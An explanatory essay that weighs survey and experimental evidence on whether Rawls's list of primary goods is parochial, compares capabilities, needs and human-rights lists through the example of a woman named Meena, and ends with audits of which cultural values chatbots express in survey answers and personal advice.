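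Rawls also puts the liberties before income, so pollsters have to ask what people would give up to keep them. He wants everyone to have the same liberties, so pollsters also have to ask whether people would allow them to their rivals. A preacher who wants to preach freely but would deny rival preachers that freedom wants a privilege rather than an equal liberty.

### Free speech and elections

Afrobarometer, a research network, interviewed 50,961 people face to face in 38 African countries in 2024 and 2025. *Africans want elections but don't trust electoral management bodies* (Malephane, Appiah and Sunderland, 2026) reports that 74 per cent wanted to choose their leaders through regular, open and honest elections, including a majority in every country. *Demand for civic space holds strong across Africa* (Okello, Appiah and Asunka, 2026) reports that, in the same interviews, 65 per cent thought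 the media should publish without government control, and 64 per cent thought people should be free to join any organisation, whether or not the government approves of it.

People can want some of these liberties without wanting others. In Tanzania, 88 per cent wanted elections and 79 per cent wanted many political parties, but only 29 per cent thought people should be free to join any organisation. About two-thirds would let the government ban organisations that go against its policies.

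Eswatini, an absolute monarchy that effectively bans political parties, is the country most like Ana's. There, 53 per cent of respondents said that the country needs many parties, up 22 points from a decade earlier. Many people there would share Ana's view, but they would probably be in the minority.

Support for elections is conditional. Across 29 African countries, it fell from 83 to 75 per cent in ten years. Africa had eleven coups between 2020 and 2025 (Journal of Democracy, 2026), and crowds often welcomed them. People who welcome a coup against a government they despise can still want to elect their leaders.

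Opinion on free speech does not divide neatly between democracies and other countries. *Free Expression Seen as Important Globally* (Poushter, Smerkovich and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 countries, most of them democracies. In the median country, 59 per cent of adults called it very important that people can say what they want without censorship. The figure was 69 per cent in Turkey and 62 per cent in the United States. Thailand (48 per cent) was close to Australia (50 per cent), and Singapore was lowest at 35 per cent.

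Support for free speech drops when people are asked about other people's speech. The Future of Free Speech (2025), an organisation that campaigns for free expression, surveyed 33 countries and found majority support for free speech in all of them, averaged over several issues. But people were less willing to allow statements that offend minorities or their own religion, or insult the national flag. Support was lowest in Muslim-majority countries and the Global South, but the wish to shield one's own religion from criticism had also grown in Sweden, France and Japan since 2021.

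### What people mean by "democracy"

People who tell pollsters they support democracy may be thinking of elections, honest judges or cheap bread. *Democracy in the Middle East & North Africa* (Robbins 2025) examines what they mean, using Arab Barometer interviews with more than 15,000 people in eight countries in 2023 and 2024. At least 73 per cent in every country agreed that democracy is the best system despite its problems. When respondents judged how essential six features were to democracy, free and fair elections came last in seven of the eight countries. In Morocco, 55 per cent called elections very essential, compared with 71 per cent for equality under the law. In Tunisia, 91 per cent called basic necessities for all very essential.

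The same people can also approve of rival systems. In Arab Barometer's *Liberal Democracy Still Favored in MENA, but Publics Increasingly Open to Alternatives*, 52 per cent of Mauritanians favour liberal democracy and 68 per cent favour rule by Islamic law even without elections, so at least a fifth must favour both. Perhaps they would accept either in place of what they have, or hope to combine the two. We cannot tell from their answers which they would choose if they could have only one.

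In *People Consistently View Elections and Civil Liberties as Key Components of Democracy*, Chu, Williamson and Yeung showed 6,150 people in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States pairs of invented countries and asked which was more democratic. A computer assigned each country's features at random, so the researchers could separate each one's effect. People were 17 percentage points more likely to pick a country if it had free and fair elections than if it had no elections. Strong civil liberties added 16 points, equal rights for men and women 14, and relative economic equality 10. Egyptians and Thais mostly gave weight to the same features as Americans.

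These results seem to conflict with Robbins's, but different methods may explain much of the difference. People who rate features one at a time can call all six essential, while people who choose between two countries have to decide which features matter more. Egypt was also not one of Robbins's eight countries, and Chu and his colleagues recruited respondents online, so their sample may have missed many poor and rural people.

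An older comparison gives another reason not to divide the world into East and West. *How East Asians View Democracy* (Columbia University Press) reports that 25.4 per cent of people in China and 29.9 per cent in democratic Japan defined democracy as freedom and liberty, compared with 59.5 per cent in Korea.

### What people would give up

Hart doubted that every rational person would refuse to exchange liberty for money. Chu, Williamson and Yeung (2025) came close to testing this in *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes*. In the same six-country surveys, they asked respondents which of two invented countries they would prefer to be born and grow up in. Each description covered ten features, including how leaders came to power, how safe the country was and how rich the respondent would be there. Respondents were 14 to 21 percentage points less likely to choose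 a country whose leaders had inherited power, seized it in a coup or won unfair elections.

The table shows what happened when a liberty or a limit on rulers competed with wealth or safety. "Rich" means wealthier than most people in the country, and "poor" means poorer than most.

| One country | The other country | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Free elections, but you are poor | No free elections, but you are rich | Free elections, by 4 points |
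| Free speech and association, but you are poor | Severe repression, but you are rich | About equal |
| A leader bound by courts and parliament, but you are poor | A leader who can bypass them, but you are rich | Wealth, by 4 points |
| Free elections, but very dangerous | No free elections, but very safe | Safety, by 5 points |
| Free speech and association, but very dangerous | Severe repression, but very safe | Safety, by 9 points |

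The preference for safety is consistent with Rawls's view, since the priority of liberty depends on favourable conditions that a very dangerous country may lack. The comparisons with wealth are harder to reconcile with it. On average, people valued escaping poverty about as much as the freedom to speak and organise, but Rawls rules out trading that freedom for wealth.

But Chu and colleagues found broadly similar preferences in all six countries, so this is not a difference between liberal citizens and everyone else. Preferences were also broadly similar among young and old, left and right, and people with and without degrees. Together, these findings are good evidence that the demand for elections doesn't depend on one particular set of aims. But Americans and Italians did not clearly put liberty first either. Since even liberal citizens do not reliably want liberty to come first, a philosopher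 who wants to defend its priority needs an argument about what citizens are owed.

Two other surveys suggest the same conclusion, though their questions were vaguer. In the Asian Barometer, which Chu and colleagues also analysed, about 1,200 people in each of nine countries said whether a crisis would justify emergency powers that limit people's rights. Willingness to accept such powers in a security crisis was high in communist Vietnam, but also in Australia and Taiwan.

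The World Values Survey asks people whether freedom or security matters more. According to *Freedom or Security*, a small project that uses the survey's seventh wave, nearly 75 per cent of Americans chose freedom, while roughly 90 per cent of people in China and Indonesia and about 60 per cent in the European Union chose security. Democracy Digest's *World Values Survey confirms democracy’s long-term, but fragile appeal* reports the researchers' explanation that everyone wants free choice, but people who grow up unsure of surviving put security first. Rawls argued similarly in 1971 that liberty matters more as a society grows richer. The researchers' explanation does not account for why most people in rich European countries also choose security.

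### Who does the choosing?

Across the 38 African countries, 75 per cent said that women should decide for themselves whether and when to marry, according to an Afrobarometer release carried by Future Media News. Only 62 per cent said the same about having children, so a fair number of people support a woman's choice about marriage but not about having children.

The World Values Survey asks people how much free choice and control they have over their lives. The blog post *Who Feels Free* (Exploring the Problem Space, 2022) notes that the answers follow the type of government less closely than one might expect. However, the question measures how free people feel rather than how much they want freedom, and someone who feels unfree may want it all the more.

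Experiments can test more directly whether choosing for oneself matters. In *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999), the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper gave word puzzles to about a hundred American children aged seven to nine. Some children chose which kind of puzzle to do, an experimenter chose for others, and a third group heard that their mothers had chosen. White American children solved more than twice as many puzzles when they chose for themselves. Children of Chinese and Japanese descent did best when they thought their mothers had chosen. In a second study, with a computer game, Asian American children did best when they thought their classmates had chosen.

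Children from Asian families do seem to mind who decides, since they did worst when the experimenter, a stranger, made the choice. Rawls wants to stop the state from assigning people jobs or religions, and for most people a government official is much more like the experimenter than like their mother. A daughter who wants her mother's advice about a career still has reason to want the law to leave the decision to her family. She has less reason to want the law to protect her from her family, which free choice of occupation also does.

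Later work supports this reading. In *Who Makes the Choice?* (2008), Bao and Lam ran similar experiments with Chinese children in Hong Kong. Personal choice mattered less to children who felt close to the adult who chose for them than to those who did not. But in another study of 147 children, those who felt they were studying willingly were more motivated, whether or not they felt close to the adults.

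In *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (2003), the psychologists Valery Chirkov, Richard Ryan and their colleagues had drawn the distinction that explains this result, between acting willingly and acting independently. A man who takes over his father's shop because he believes in keeping the family together acts willingly, though he depends on his family. A man who leaves home because his friends would mock him for staying acts independently but not willingly.

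In one study, 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States gave their reasons for following various customs, some individualist and some collectivist. In all four countries, people who followed customs because they agreed with them tended to have higher well-being than people who did so from pressure or guilt. People also found it easier to agree with customs that treat everyone as equals than with hierarchical ones.

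The study shows only a correlation, and happier people may view their customs more favorably. If the link is causal, it supports Rawls's case against forcing people to follow a way of life, but it does not show that people need many options or must keep questioning their beliefs. The woman in Cairo who trained herself to be modest, for example, was acting as willingly as anyone could.

### Choosing rules for income behind a veil

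The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer turned Rawls's original position into an experiment. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes one version, with 34 groups of five university students. The students compared four rules for distributing income: make the lowest income as high as possible, maximise the average, maximise the average above a guaranteed minimum, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor. They knew the chances of being in each of five income classes but not which class they would be in. After they chose a rule, a random draw assigned them a class, and the experimenters paid them $1 for every $10,000 of income.

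Suppose the students can choose among three schemes.

| Scheme | Average income | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|
| A | 21,000 | 12,000 |
| B | 18,000 | 15,000 |
| C | 20,000 | 14,000 |

Someone who cares only about the average chooses A. Someone who applies Rawls's difference principle to income alone chooses B. A group that wants the highest average with nobody below 14,000 chooses C.

In *Choosing Justice* (1992), Frohlich and Oppenheimer report that most groups in their experiments wanted a guaranteed minimum and hardly any chose Rawls's difference principle. In *Principles of Distributive Justice* (1991), Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa found that a guaranteed minimum was also the most popular choice among Polish students, who had grown up under communist rule.

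So the wish to protect people from poverty without equalising incomes is not unique to capitalist countries. But the experiments cannot show that everyone wants income, because the researchers paid the students in money and took for granted that they would want more of it. The students also made no decisions about votes, religion or public offices, so the experiments did not test most of Rawls's list.

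### Do people answer honestly?

People in an authoritarian state may be afraid to tell an interviewer what they think. 28 per cent of Afrobarometer's respondents thought that powerful people could probably find out how they had voted, even in a secret ballot.

Researchers can reduce this fear with a list experiment, in which nobody has to reveal their own view of the government. They give half their respondents three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". If the first half agree with 1.8 statements on average and the second half with 2.5, the difference of 0.7 suggests that about 70 per cent support the government.

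In *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (2019), Robinson and Tannenberg used a list experiment in an online survey in China and found support for the regime about 25 points lower than when they asked directly. In Russia in 2015, Timothy Frye and his colleagues found a much smaller gap for Vladimir Putin, whose support stayed near 80 per cent. They later warned that list experiments can make people and causes look less popular than they are even when nobody has a reason to lie, so fear may not explain all of the gap in China.

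These experiments measured support for rulers, not the desire for liberties. But if people hide their dislike of a government, some probably also hide a wish for freedoms that it forbids, and ordinary surveys will then understate demand for those freedoms. Surveys can also overstate it where a ruler holds elections and calls his country a democracy, because praising elections and democracy is then the safe answer. The invented countries in the six-country experiment help with both problems. Someone who chooses a country with free elections could have chosen it for its hospitals, so a single choice doesn't reveal what that person thinks of elections.

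### Wants that fit what people can get

People can also answer honestly but want less because they have never had a chance of more. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), compared them to the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and concludes that they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want something else. The fox does not choose to stop wanting the grapes, and he would probably want them again if he could reach them.

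Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in the Indian state of Kerala for many years. Men there earned more, and only they could be promoted to skilled work. Jayamma did not complain and seemed to regard this as how things were. Nussbaum concludes that we cannot decide what people are owed just by asking whether they are satisfied.

Pavel, the steward whose birth bars him from owning land, may be content only because he has stopped wanting what he can't have. But if we dismiss every contented answer for this reason, no survey could count against Rawls. Circumstances can shape liberals' preferences too. An American may put freedom before security because she has never had to worry about armed men at her door.

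The American philosopher Serene Khader proposes a more careful test in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She argues that a preference is suspect if it is bad for a person's basic well-being, if she formed it in bad conditions, and if she would probably give it up in better ones. Khader does not assume that people with such preferences cannot think for themselves. A woman who eats last may want more food but judge that a quarrel with her husband would be worse than eating less. Outsiders therefore have to ask her what trade-off she is making and why.

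In eight countries surveyed by Afrobarometer, support for freedom of association is generally higher where fewer people feel they have it. In Madagascar, Togo, Congo-Brazzaville and Comoros, fewer than a third of people feel completely free to join any political organisation, yet between 66 and 86 per cent want freedom of association. In Sierra Leone, The Gambia, Liberia and Ghana, at least 80 per cent feel completely free, but support for that freedom ranges from 29 to 68 per cent. We would expect the opposite pattern if people generally learned to want only what they had. Perhaps people notice this liberty most when they lack it. A comparison of eight countries cannot rule out that some individuals have adapted their wants in this way, but it counts against assuming that whole populations have.

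### The evidence for each good

**Basic liberties.** The evidence is strongest for elections, which majorities want in every African country surveyed and which mattered more than personal wealth to participants in the six-country experiment. But people can want elections without wanting equal votes. A Confucian who would give extra power to people who pass examinations could answer yes to most of these questions. Free speech also has wide support, but people give it up more readily than elections and often do not want it for speakers who offend them. Protection by the law may have broader appeal than either. In Kuwait, 94 per cent of respondents called equality under the law very essential to democracy.

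The evidence on whether people want free movement and choice of occupation is mostly indirect. Experiments suggest that people in many cultures dislike having a stranger choose for them, but some are happy to let their families choose. For more direct evidence, researchers would have to ask people whether a person may refuse her family's choice of job.

Access to offices has the least evidence behind it. People in the six-country experiment preferred countries that treat minorities fairly, but they also preferred to belong to the majority. Neither finding shows whether a Muslim in Kazanistan would open the highest offices to Elias, the Christian shopkeeper.

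**Income and wealth.** Nearly everyone seems to want enough money to escape poverty. People in the six-country experiment were 12 points more likely to choose a country where they would be rich than one where they would be poor. Support is much weaker for giving the poorest group as much as any workable scheme allows.

**The social bases of self-respect.** Robbins has more relevant evidence about these than self-esteem scores, which reveal little about them. He asked half of his respondents what was essential to dignity, or *karāma*, the word many protesters used in the Arab uprisings of 2011. Basic necessities came first in five countries and equality under the law in the other three, while elections came last everywhere except Mauritania. Most people still called elections very essential to democracy.

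## Would capabilities, needs or human rights make a less parochial list?

Capabilities, needs and human rights each improve on Rawls's list in some way, but none is less parochial in every sense. Capabilities suit a wider range of people because they take into account that some people need more money than others to live equally well. A theory of needs relies least on democratic ideas, and human rights have the widest official support. But the lists that most clearly support a woman whose family makes her choices for her all depend on an ideal of personal choice that some people reject.

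Suppose Meena is 22 and lives on her family's farm. She eats well, and her neighbours respect her enough to ask her to check the scales when they sell grain. But her father will choose her husband, and he has decided that she will work in the orchard, though she would rather work at the veterinary clinic in the next town. The law lets adults marry and work as they please, but nobody in the village can remember a daughter who defied her father on either matter.

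Rawls's list shows little wrong with Meena's position. She has the same legal rights as her brother, and her family has a comfortable income. Rawls insisted that women keep their rights as citizens inside the family, so he would want the courts to help Meena if she asked. But adding up her primary goods does not show how hard it would be for her to ask for their help.

### The same goods, different lives

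The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has argued since the late 1970s that Rawls is wrong to compare people by their shares of primary goods. People value goods such as money and rights for what they can do with them, and the same goods do more for some people than for others. Sen therefore compares people's capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to do or be various things. A monk who fasts and a labourer who cannot afford food may be equally hungry, but only the monk has the capability to eat.

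Sen (2009), in *The Idea of Justice*, illustrates the point with Wiebke Kuklys's study of poverty in Britain. Kuklys found that 17.9 per cent of people lived in families with incomes below the poverty line. Among people in families with a disabled member, the figure was 23.1 per cent, and it rose to 47.4 per cent once she allowed for the extra costs of disability. Climate, disease, public services and custom also affect what an income can do. Adam Smith noticed in the eighteenth century, for example, that people in a richer society need better clothes to appear in public without shame. A list of goods can therefore be parochial even if everyone wants everything on it, because an amount that is enough in one place may be too little in another.

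Rawls expected legislators to provide for special needs such as blindness after a society had set up its basic institutions. Sen thinks this comes too late and covers too little, since needs differ among people generally, not just in a few hard cases.

Rawls gave a more general reply in a note in *The Law of Peoples*. He granted that what people can do is more fundamental than the goods they hold, and said that Sen's idea is needed to explain why using primary goods is appropriate. But he thought a society could not gather and sensibly apply all the information that a direct measure of capabilities requires. Anyone can observe a citizen's share of primary goods. Rawls argued that by building those goods into its principles of justice, a society may come as close as it can in practice to a fair distribution of Sen's freedoms.

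The reply is a strong objection to fully comparing everyone's capabilities. Even deciding whether one person has one capability can be difficult. The British philosopher Bernard Williams asked whether someone in Los Angeles has the capability to breathe clean air if she could do so only by moving away at great sacrifice. Meena could take a bus to the clinic tomorrow and ask for a job, but she might lose her family. An official would have to decide how much someone can be made to give up before an opportunity is no longer real, and people who value family differently will disagree about that.

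But a government can learn a good deal without comparing everyone completely. In many countries, household surveyors already ask women who decides about their health care and the family's large purchases. Sen points out that families may spend more on sons than on daughters, and he suggests checking for this by looking at girls' death rates, illnesses and nutrition. Meena would do well on all of these measures, so surveyors would miss her problem unless they asked who chooses husbands and jobs.

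### Who takes part in the reasoning?

Sen also objects to how Rawls justifies his list. In the original position for a single society, only that society's members are represented, which Sen calls "closed impartiality". The veil of ignorance does not protect against prejudices that the whole society shares. Sen's extreme example is the Taliban's demand that only Islamic clerics committed to sharia should try Osama bin Laden. Such a court could in principle have shown him no personal favour, but its judges would all have accepted the same religious code.

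Closed impartiality also leaves out people whom a decision affects from a distance. If a rich country subsidises its farmers, the price of Meena's grain may fall, but nobody in that country's original position represents her. Rawls's second original position, for relations among peoples, gives her country a representative. Sen replies that people also have ties across borders that do not go through their governments. An American feminist who wants to help women in Sudan may act out of concern for other women, without thinking about relations between the two nations.

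Sen prefers the "open impartiality" of Smith's impartial spectator, who considers how a practice looks to people near and far. Meena's neighbours would have to hear from people in villages where daughters choose their own husbands. People in an American city might have to hear what those neighbours think of how the city treats old people. Each group would have to answer the other's view, though not adopt it.

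Elmore (2025), in *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality*, argues that Rawls's theory can easily accommodate this. That is plausible, because the philosophers who set up the original position can read and listen to anyone before they decide what the parties know. But Sen can accept this and still object that Rawls's procedure does not require them to.

Open impartiality could make the reasons for a list less parochial, but it does not produce a list. Nussbaum notes in *Creating Capabilities* (2011) that Sen sets neither a specific list of capabilities nor a minimum level of them. Sen has also accepted that the importance people give to each capability will depend partly on their culture. Because he leaves these questions open, his theory is hard to call parochial, but it is of limited help to Meena. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum objects that freedom in general is no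 guide to justice, since some freedoms matter more than others and some are bad. For example, Meena's father would lose a freedom if he could no longer choose his son-in-law.

### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum therefore names ten capabilities and argues that every citizen should have at least a minimum of each. The table applies her list to Meena.

| Capability | What it includes | Meena's position |
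|---|---|---|
| Life | Living to a normal age | Secure |
| Bodily health | Good health, food and shelter | Secure |
| Bodily integrity | Free movement, safety from assault, sexual choice | Safe in the village, but with no say over whom she marries |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Education, self-expression, worship | Mostly secure |
| Emotions | Love, grief and justified anger | Close to her family, but afraid to show anger at her father |
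| Practical reason | Forming and examining a conception of the good | Free to think, but not to act on her conclusions |
| Affiliation | Friendship, self-respect and treatment as an equal | Respected, but not as her brother's equal |
| Other species | Living with animals, plants and nature | Secure |
| Play | Laughter and recreation | Secure |
| Control over one's environment | Political participation, property, seeking work on equal terms | Able to vote, but not to apply for a job |

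Nussbaum thinks all ten capabilities matter, so Meena's good food and safe home cannot make up for the ones she lacks. Under this list, Meena has a clear complaint even though the law has not wronged her.

The content of Nussbaum's list is less parochial than it may look, because she wants people to have these opportunities but does not require anyone to use them. Meena's cousin may let her father choose her husband, and a monk may give up property and recreation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* explains that Nussbaum wants a list substantial enough to judge different societies by but vague enough to let people live in their own ways.

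Yet Nussbaum gives special emphasis to practical reason and affiliation, and these two capabilities bring back much of Rawls's idea of the person. Practical reason is close to his second moral power, and affiliation includes being treated as someone of equal worth regardless of sex, caste or religion. Ana, the loyal subject of a hereditary king, has no more reason to accept these than to accept free and equal citizenship. Nussbaum's full list would also rule out more practices in a country like Ana's than Rawls's would, because it covers family life and personal relationships as well as the main public institutions.

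The scope of the list is harder to determine. Nussbaum means it for the whole world, but *Public Reason and the Central Human Capabilities* (2025) describes the ten capabilities as a basis for agreement on what a constitutional democracy owes its citizens. It also quotes Nussbaum as leaving the exact minimum to each nation's history and traditions. A parliament might decide that a daughter has enough choice if she can refuse two suitors but must accept the third. Nussbaum would presumably say that this falls below any acceptable minimum, but then she would be setting the limit herself instead of leaving it to the nation's traditions.

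### Whose intuitions count?

Nussbaum's main argument for her list compares moral theories with intuitions that she thinks people hold securely all over the world, such as the belief that rape violates human dignity. A supporting argument appeals to what people want when they are well informed and used to being treated with dignity. She also hopes for an overlapping consensus on the list.

In *Reasoning about well-being*, the feminist philosopher Alison Jaggar (2006) questions both arguments. Suppose Meena's mother thinks that a good daughter marries the man her father picks. If her view is excluded as a mistaken intuition or an uninformed desire, the people still consulted mostly agree with Nussbaum already. Jaggar objects that this gives those who endorse the list, often educated people in rich countries, the final authority to judge everyone else's views. They have no comparable procedure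 for discovering their own mistakes, such as a capability they have left out.

Nussbaum has good reason not to take every preference at face value, as her example of Jayamma, the brick carrier, illustrates. But if only people who already believe in equal dignity count as well informed, their agreement is not independent evidence that equal dignity belongs on the list.

Jaggar would keep the ten capabilities but base them on open discussion in which people can challenge the list itself. *A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory* develops a justification of this kind. Such a discussion would give Meena's mother a hearing, but Meena might not dare to contradict her father in front of the village. For the discussion to be fair, she must be able to speak safely and be taken seriously, yet these are among the things the discussion is supposed to justify. So Jaggar's method needs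 a short initial list, which it could then correct and extend.

The legal philosopher Iris van Domselaar finds a related tension in Nussbaum's theory. If the ten capabilities are right whatever people think, it is unclear why the theory also needs an overlapping consensus. But if the list depends on that consensus, it may omit some of them. *Public Reason and the Central Human Capabilities* suggests a compromise in which people of every outlook may contribute principles of equal weight, then revise or remove any that contradict one another. This treats everyone as an equal, but in Meena's village it would produce one principle that fathers choose their daughters' husbands and another that daughters choose their own, and the rule against contradictions gives no basis for deciding which to remove.

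### Health and autonomy

The British social scientists Len Doyal and Ian Gough try to start from a claim that people with opposed values cannot easily deny. In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), they argue that whatever people want to do, they suffer serious harm if they cannot take part in the life of a society. To take part, they need physical health and enough autonomy to decide what to do and how to do it. Autonomy requires some understanding of one's society, reasonable mental health and opportunities for significant action.

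This resembles Rawls's 1971 argument that primary goods are useful for any plan of life, but Doyal and Gough choose things that are much harder to do without. A steward and a rebel both need clean water and the ability to understand what others expect of them. Doyal and Gough also separate needs from the things that satisfy them. A nomad's tent and a flat in Oslo can both meet the need for shelter, so the same list can apply in very different places. Their eleven more specific requirements include nutritious food, economic security, basic education and safe childbearing.

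Meena is healthy, understands her society and plays a useful part in it. She seems to have enough autonomy to be a daughter, a wife and an orchard keeper. But Doyal and Gough also describe a higher level, critical autonomy, which lets people question the rules of their culture and try to change them or leave. Meena lacks much of this. Ana could accept the argument for ordinary autonomy but reject the higher level, because people can take part in their society's life without being able to overturn its rules. The theory's justification is therefore least parochial for ordinary autonomy, but this part of the theory offers Meena the least because she already seems to have that autonomy.

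Gough, in *El enfoque de las capacidades de M. Nussbaum* ("Nussbaum's Capabilities Approach"), notes that he and Doyal finished their book without knowing of Nussbaum's first paper on capabilities. That they independently arrived at similar lists is some evidence that the lists aren't parochial, though it would be stronger if the writers had come from more varied places. Because the theory of needs arranges its requirements in a hierarchy, it gives a poor country choosing between clean water and recreation more guidance than Nussbaum's ten equally important capabilities do.

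### Rights that governments have accepted

Human rights have support that philosophers' lists lack, because governments have voted for them. In 1948 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Article 16 requires the free and full consent of both spouses to a marriage. The Declaration also covers free choice of employment, which Rawls's shorter list of human rights omits.

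The vote on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not fully worldwide. European powers still ruled most of Africa and parts of Asia, whose peoples had no delegates of their own. The executive board of the American Anthropological Association had warned in 1947 against a declaration that expressed only the values of Western Europe and America. Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the Soviet bloc abstained, Saudi Arabia partly over marriage and the freedom to change religion. But delegates from China, Lebanon, India and Chile helped to write the declaration, and the Indian delegate Hansa Mehta is widely credited with changing its first article from "all men" to "all human beings".

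Almost every state has since joined the 1979 convention on discrimination against women, which gives women the same right as men to choose a spouse. But some states, including Egypt, India and Israel, have qualified their acceptance of its article on marriage, usually to protect religious or community law. Official agreement is therefore weakest on one of the points where Meena needs it most. Even if every government agreed fully, that would not show that the women they govern had agreed, or that those who objected were wrong.

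Signatures are still useful in practice. If Meena's government has accepted the right to choose a spouse, she can demand that it keep its word without first persuading anyone that citizens are free and equal. The philosophical case for human rights need not depend on citizenship either. Sen points out that people claim the right not to be tortured as human beings, whatever their country and whatever its government supports.

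A right can also exist in law and change nothing, as with Meena's right to choose her work. Nussbaum prefers to speak of capabilities partly because people who receive what they have a right to may still not be equally able to use it. Her other reason is that speaking of capabilities avoids the argument over whether human rights are Western. But the change is only in vocabulary, since a father who rejects his daughter's right to choose a husband will also reject her capability to do so.

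### Primary goods for whole peoples

Another way to reduce the dispute is to draw up the list for peoples instead of individuals. Hoitink (2013), in *Global Justice as Fairness*, imagines a global original position whose parties represent peoples but do not know their own people's view of domestic justice, so they cannot choose rules that favour liberal or nonliberal societies. The parties rely on "global primary goods", which a people needs to act as a political group and to have a standing among other peoples like a citizen's.

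Hoitink's parties choose two principles. One sets up a system of human rights that secures the minimum conditions for a people to keep acting as a political group. The other aims to protect peoples from domination, meaning subjection to another's arbitrary power. A small country may be dominated by a powerful neighbour that leaves it alone, if the neighbour could ruin it at will.

This list is less parochial in scope than Rawls's because it does not expect every people to adopt a liberal view of justice at home, so Hoitink hopes for a much broader consensus than Rawls's domestic theory could attract. But the global primary goods belong to Meena's people, not to her. The principle of human rights protects her only where her people could not function politically without that protection, and a people can probably govern itself while fathers arrange its marriages. The idea of domination describes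 her situation well, since she depends on her father's will even when he is kind. But the second principle applies that idea to relations between peoples.

### Too thin to decide anything?

The American political theorist Michael Walzer argues in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that any list of basic goods covering every society would be too abstract to help much in deciding who should get what. He thinks people have to know what a good means to them before they can share it out fairly. Bread, for example, can be food, a gift to a guest or part of a religious rite. If a village has 100 loaves and its religion requires 20 of them as an offering, a list that includes "food" does not settle whether the villagers may burn those 20 instead of eating them.

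Walzer's objection works well against using a list as a complete theory of distribution, but a list can rule some things out without settling everything else. If five children will starve unless they get the 20 loaves, a list of needs gives a strong reason to feed them. The right to marry only with free and full consent is also fairly specific. It rules out what Meena's father plans to do, whatever marriage means in the village. But people like Ana may reject that right, so a list made specific enough to avoid Walzer's charge of thinness can lose some of its support.

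Walzer would rather begin with what marriage means to the people involved. If they all understand it as an alliance between two families, the families should arrange it. He accepted that in a society whose members really shared a belief in hierarchy, justice would support inequality. But he also thought that when people disagree about what a good means, their institutions must give them ways to express the disagreement. Meena already disagrees, but if she keeps quiet because she fears her father, her neighbours may suppose that the whole village shares their view of marriage. To find out, they would first have to make it safe for her to answer, and the freedom to speak is one of the liberties on Rawls's list.

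## Whose political and communal values do deployed AI models express?

Deployed AI models mostly express Western views on family, marriage and sex, even when a Chinese company made them. They are less consistent on authority. They tend to encourage people to choose their own spouses, but also encourage them to be cautious about contradicting a manager. Developers' published rules protect some liberties everywhere and leave others to governments, businesses and users.

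Suppose Meena's father plans to choose her husband, and she asks a chatbot what to do. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to write from enormous amounts of text. The companies then train the models further to give the kinds of answers they want. The model will answer Meena even if nobody has decided during this process what a daughter owes her father.

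### How an audit works

Researchers often study which views a model expresses by asking it questions from a survey that people in many countries have already answered. In the World Values Survey, for example, people rate how justifiable divorce is from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Researchers ask a model the same question repeatedly, because its answer can vary, and compare its answers with people's.

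In this invented example, the brackets show how far each rating is above or below its row's average. Measuring ratings this way keeps a habit of giving high marks from being mistaken for a difference in values.

| | Divorce | Casual sex | Parents hitting children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 (+3) | 6 (+1) | 1 (−4) |
| Country A | 6 (+1) | 5 (0) | 4 (−1) |
| Country B | 3 (0) | 2 (−1) | 4 (+1) |

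Multiplying the model's and country A's bracketed numbers in each column and adding the results gives 3 + 0 + 4 = 7. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and dividing 7 by the product of the two rows' lengths gives 7 ÷ (5.10 × 1.41), or about 0.97. This score, cosine similarity, runs from 1 for the same pattern to −1 for the opposite one. For country B it is −0.69, so the model's answers resemble those of country A.

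In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and her colleagues compared models' answers with those of American poll respondents and found that training on human feedback had moved the models towards the opinions of liberal, educated people. In a worldwide comparison, Esin Durmus and her colleagues (2023) found that a model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Tao and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), found that five of OpenAI's GPT models expressed values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They also found that naming a country in the question brought the later models' answers closer to that country's values for 71 to 81 per cent of countries.

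### Advice about family and work

Few users ask a chatbot to fill in a survey, so Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and a disagreement with a manager. The questions covered ten countries and seven languages. Two other models scored each answer on a scale from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first).

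The study then converted a related World Values Survey result from each country to the same scale and subtracted it from the advice's score. Indian opinion on women's careers, for instance, scored 2.08, so advice that scored 3.9 would be 1.82 points more individualist.

Across 840 answers, the average gap between the models' answers and local survey answers was 0.76 points, and it reached 1.85 for Nigeria. By topic, the gap was 1.85 for women's careers after marriage, about 1.8 for arranged marriage and 1.44 for unhappy marriages, but it was close to zero for conflicts between religion and a career. On challenging a manager, the models were 0.26 points *more* deferential than the survey answers. Meena wants a job at a veterinary clinic and a say in her marriage. The models differ most from local opinion on these topics, and they would probably encourage her.

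Japan was the only country whose users got advice more group-minded than local survey answers, with a gap of 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models learned an outdated stereotype of Japan from their training text.

The direction of these gaps is more reliable than their size. The study compared advice on arranged marriage with people's views on divorce, but someone can accept divorce and still expect parents to choose the spouse. Advice to be careful with a manager may reflect the risk of losing a job rather than respect for rank. The two scoring models' ratings were only moderately correlated (0.575).

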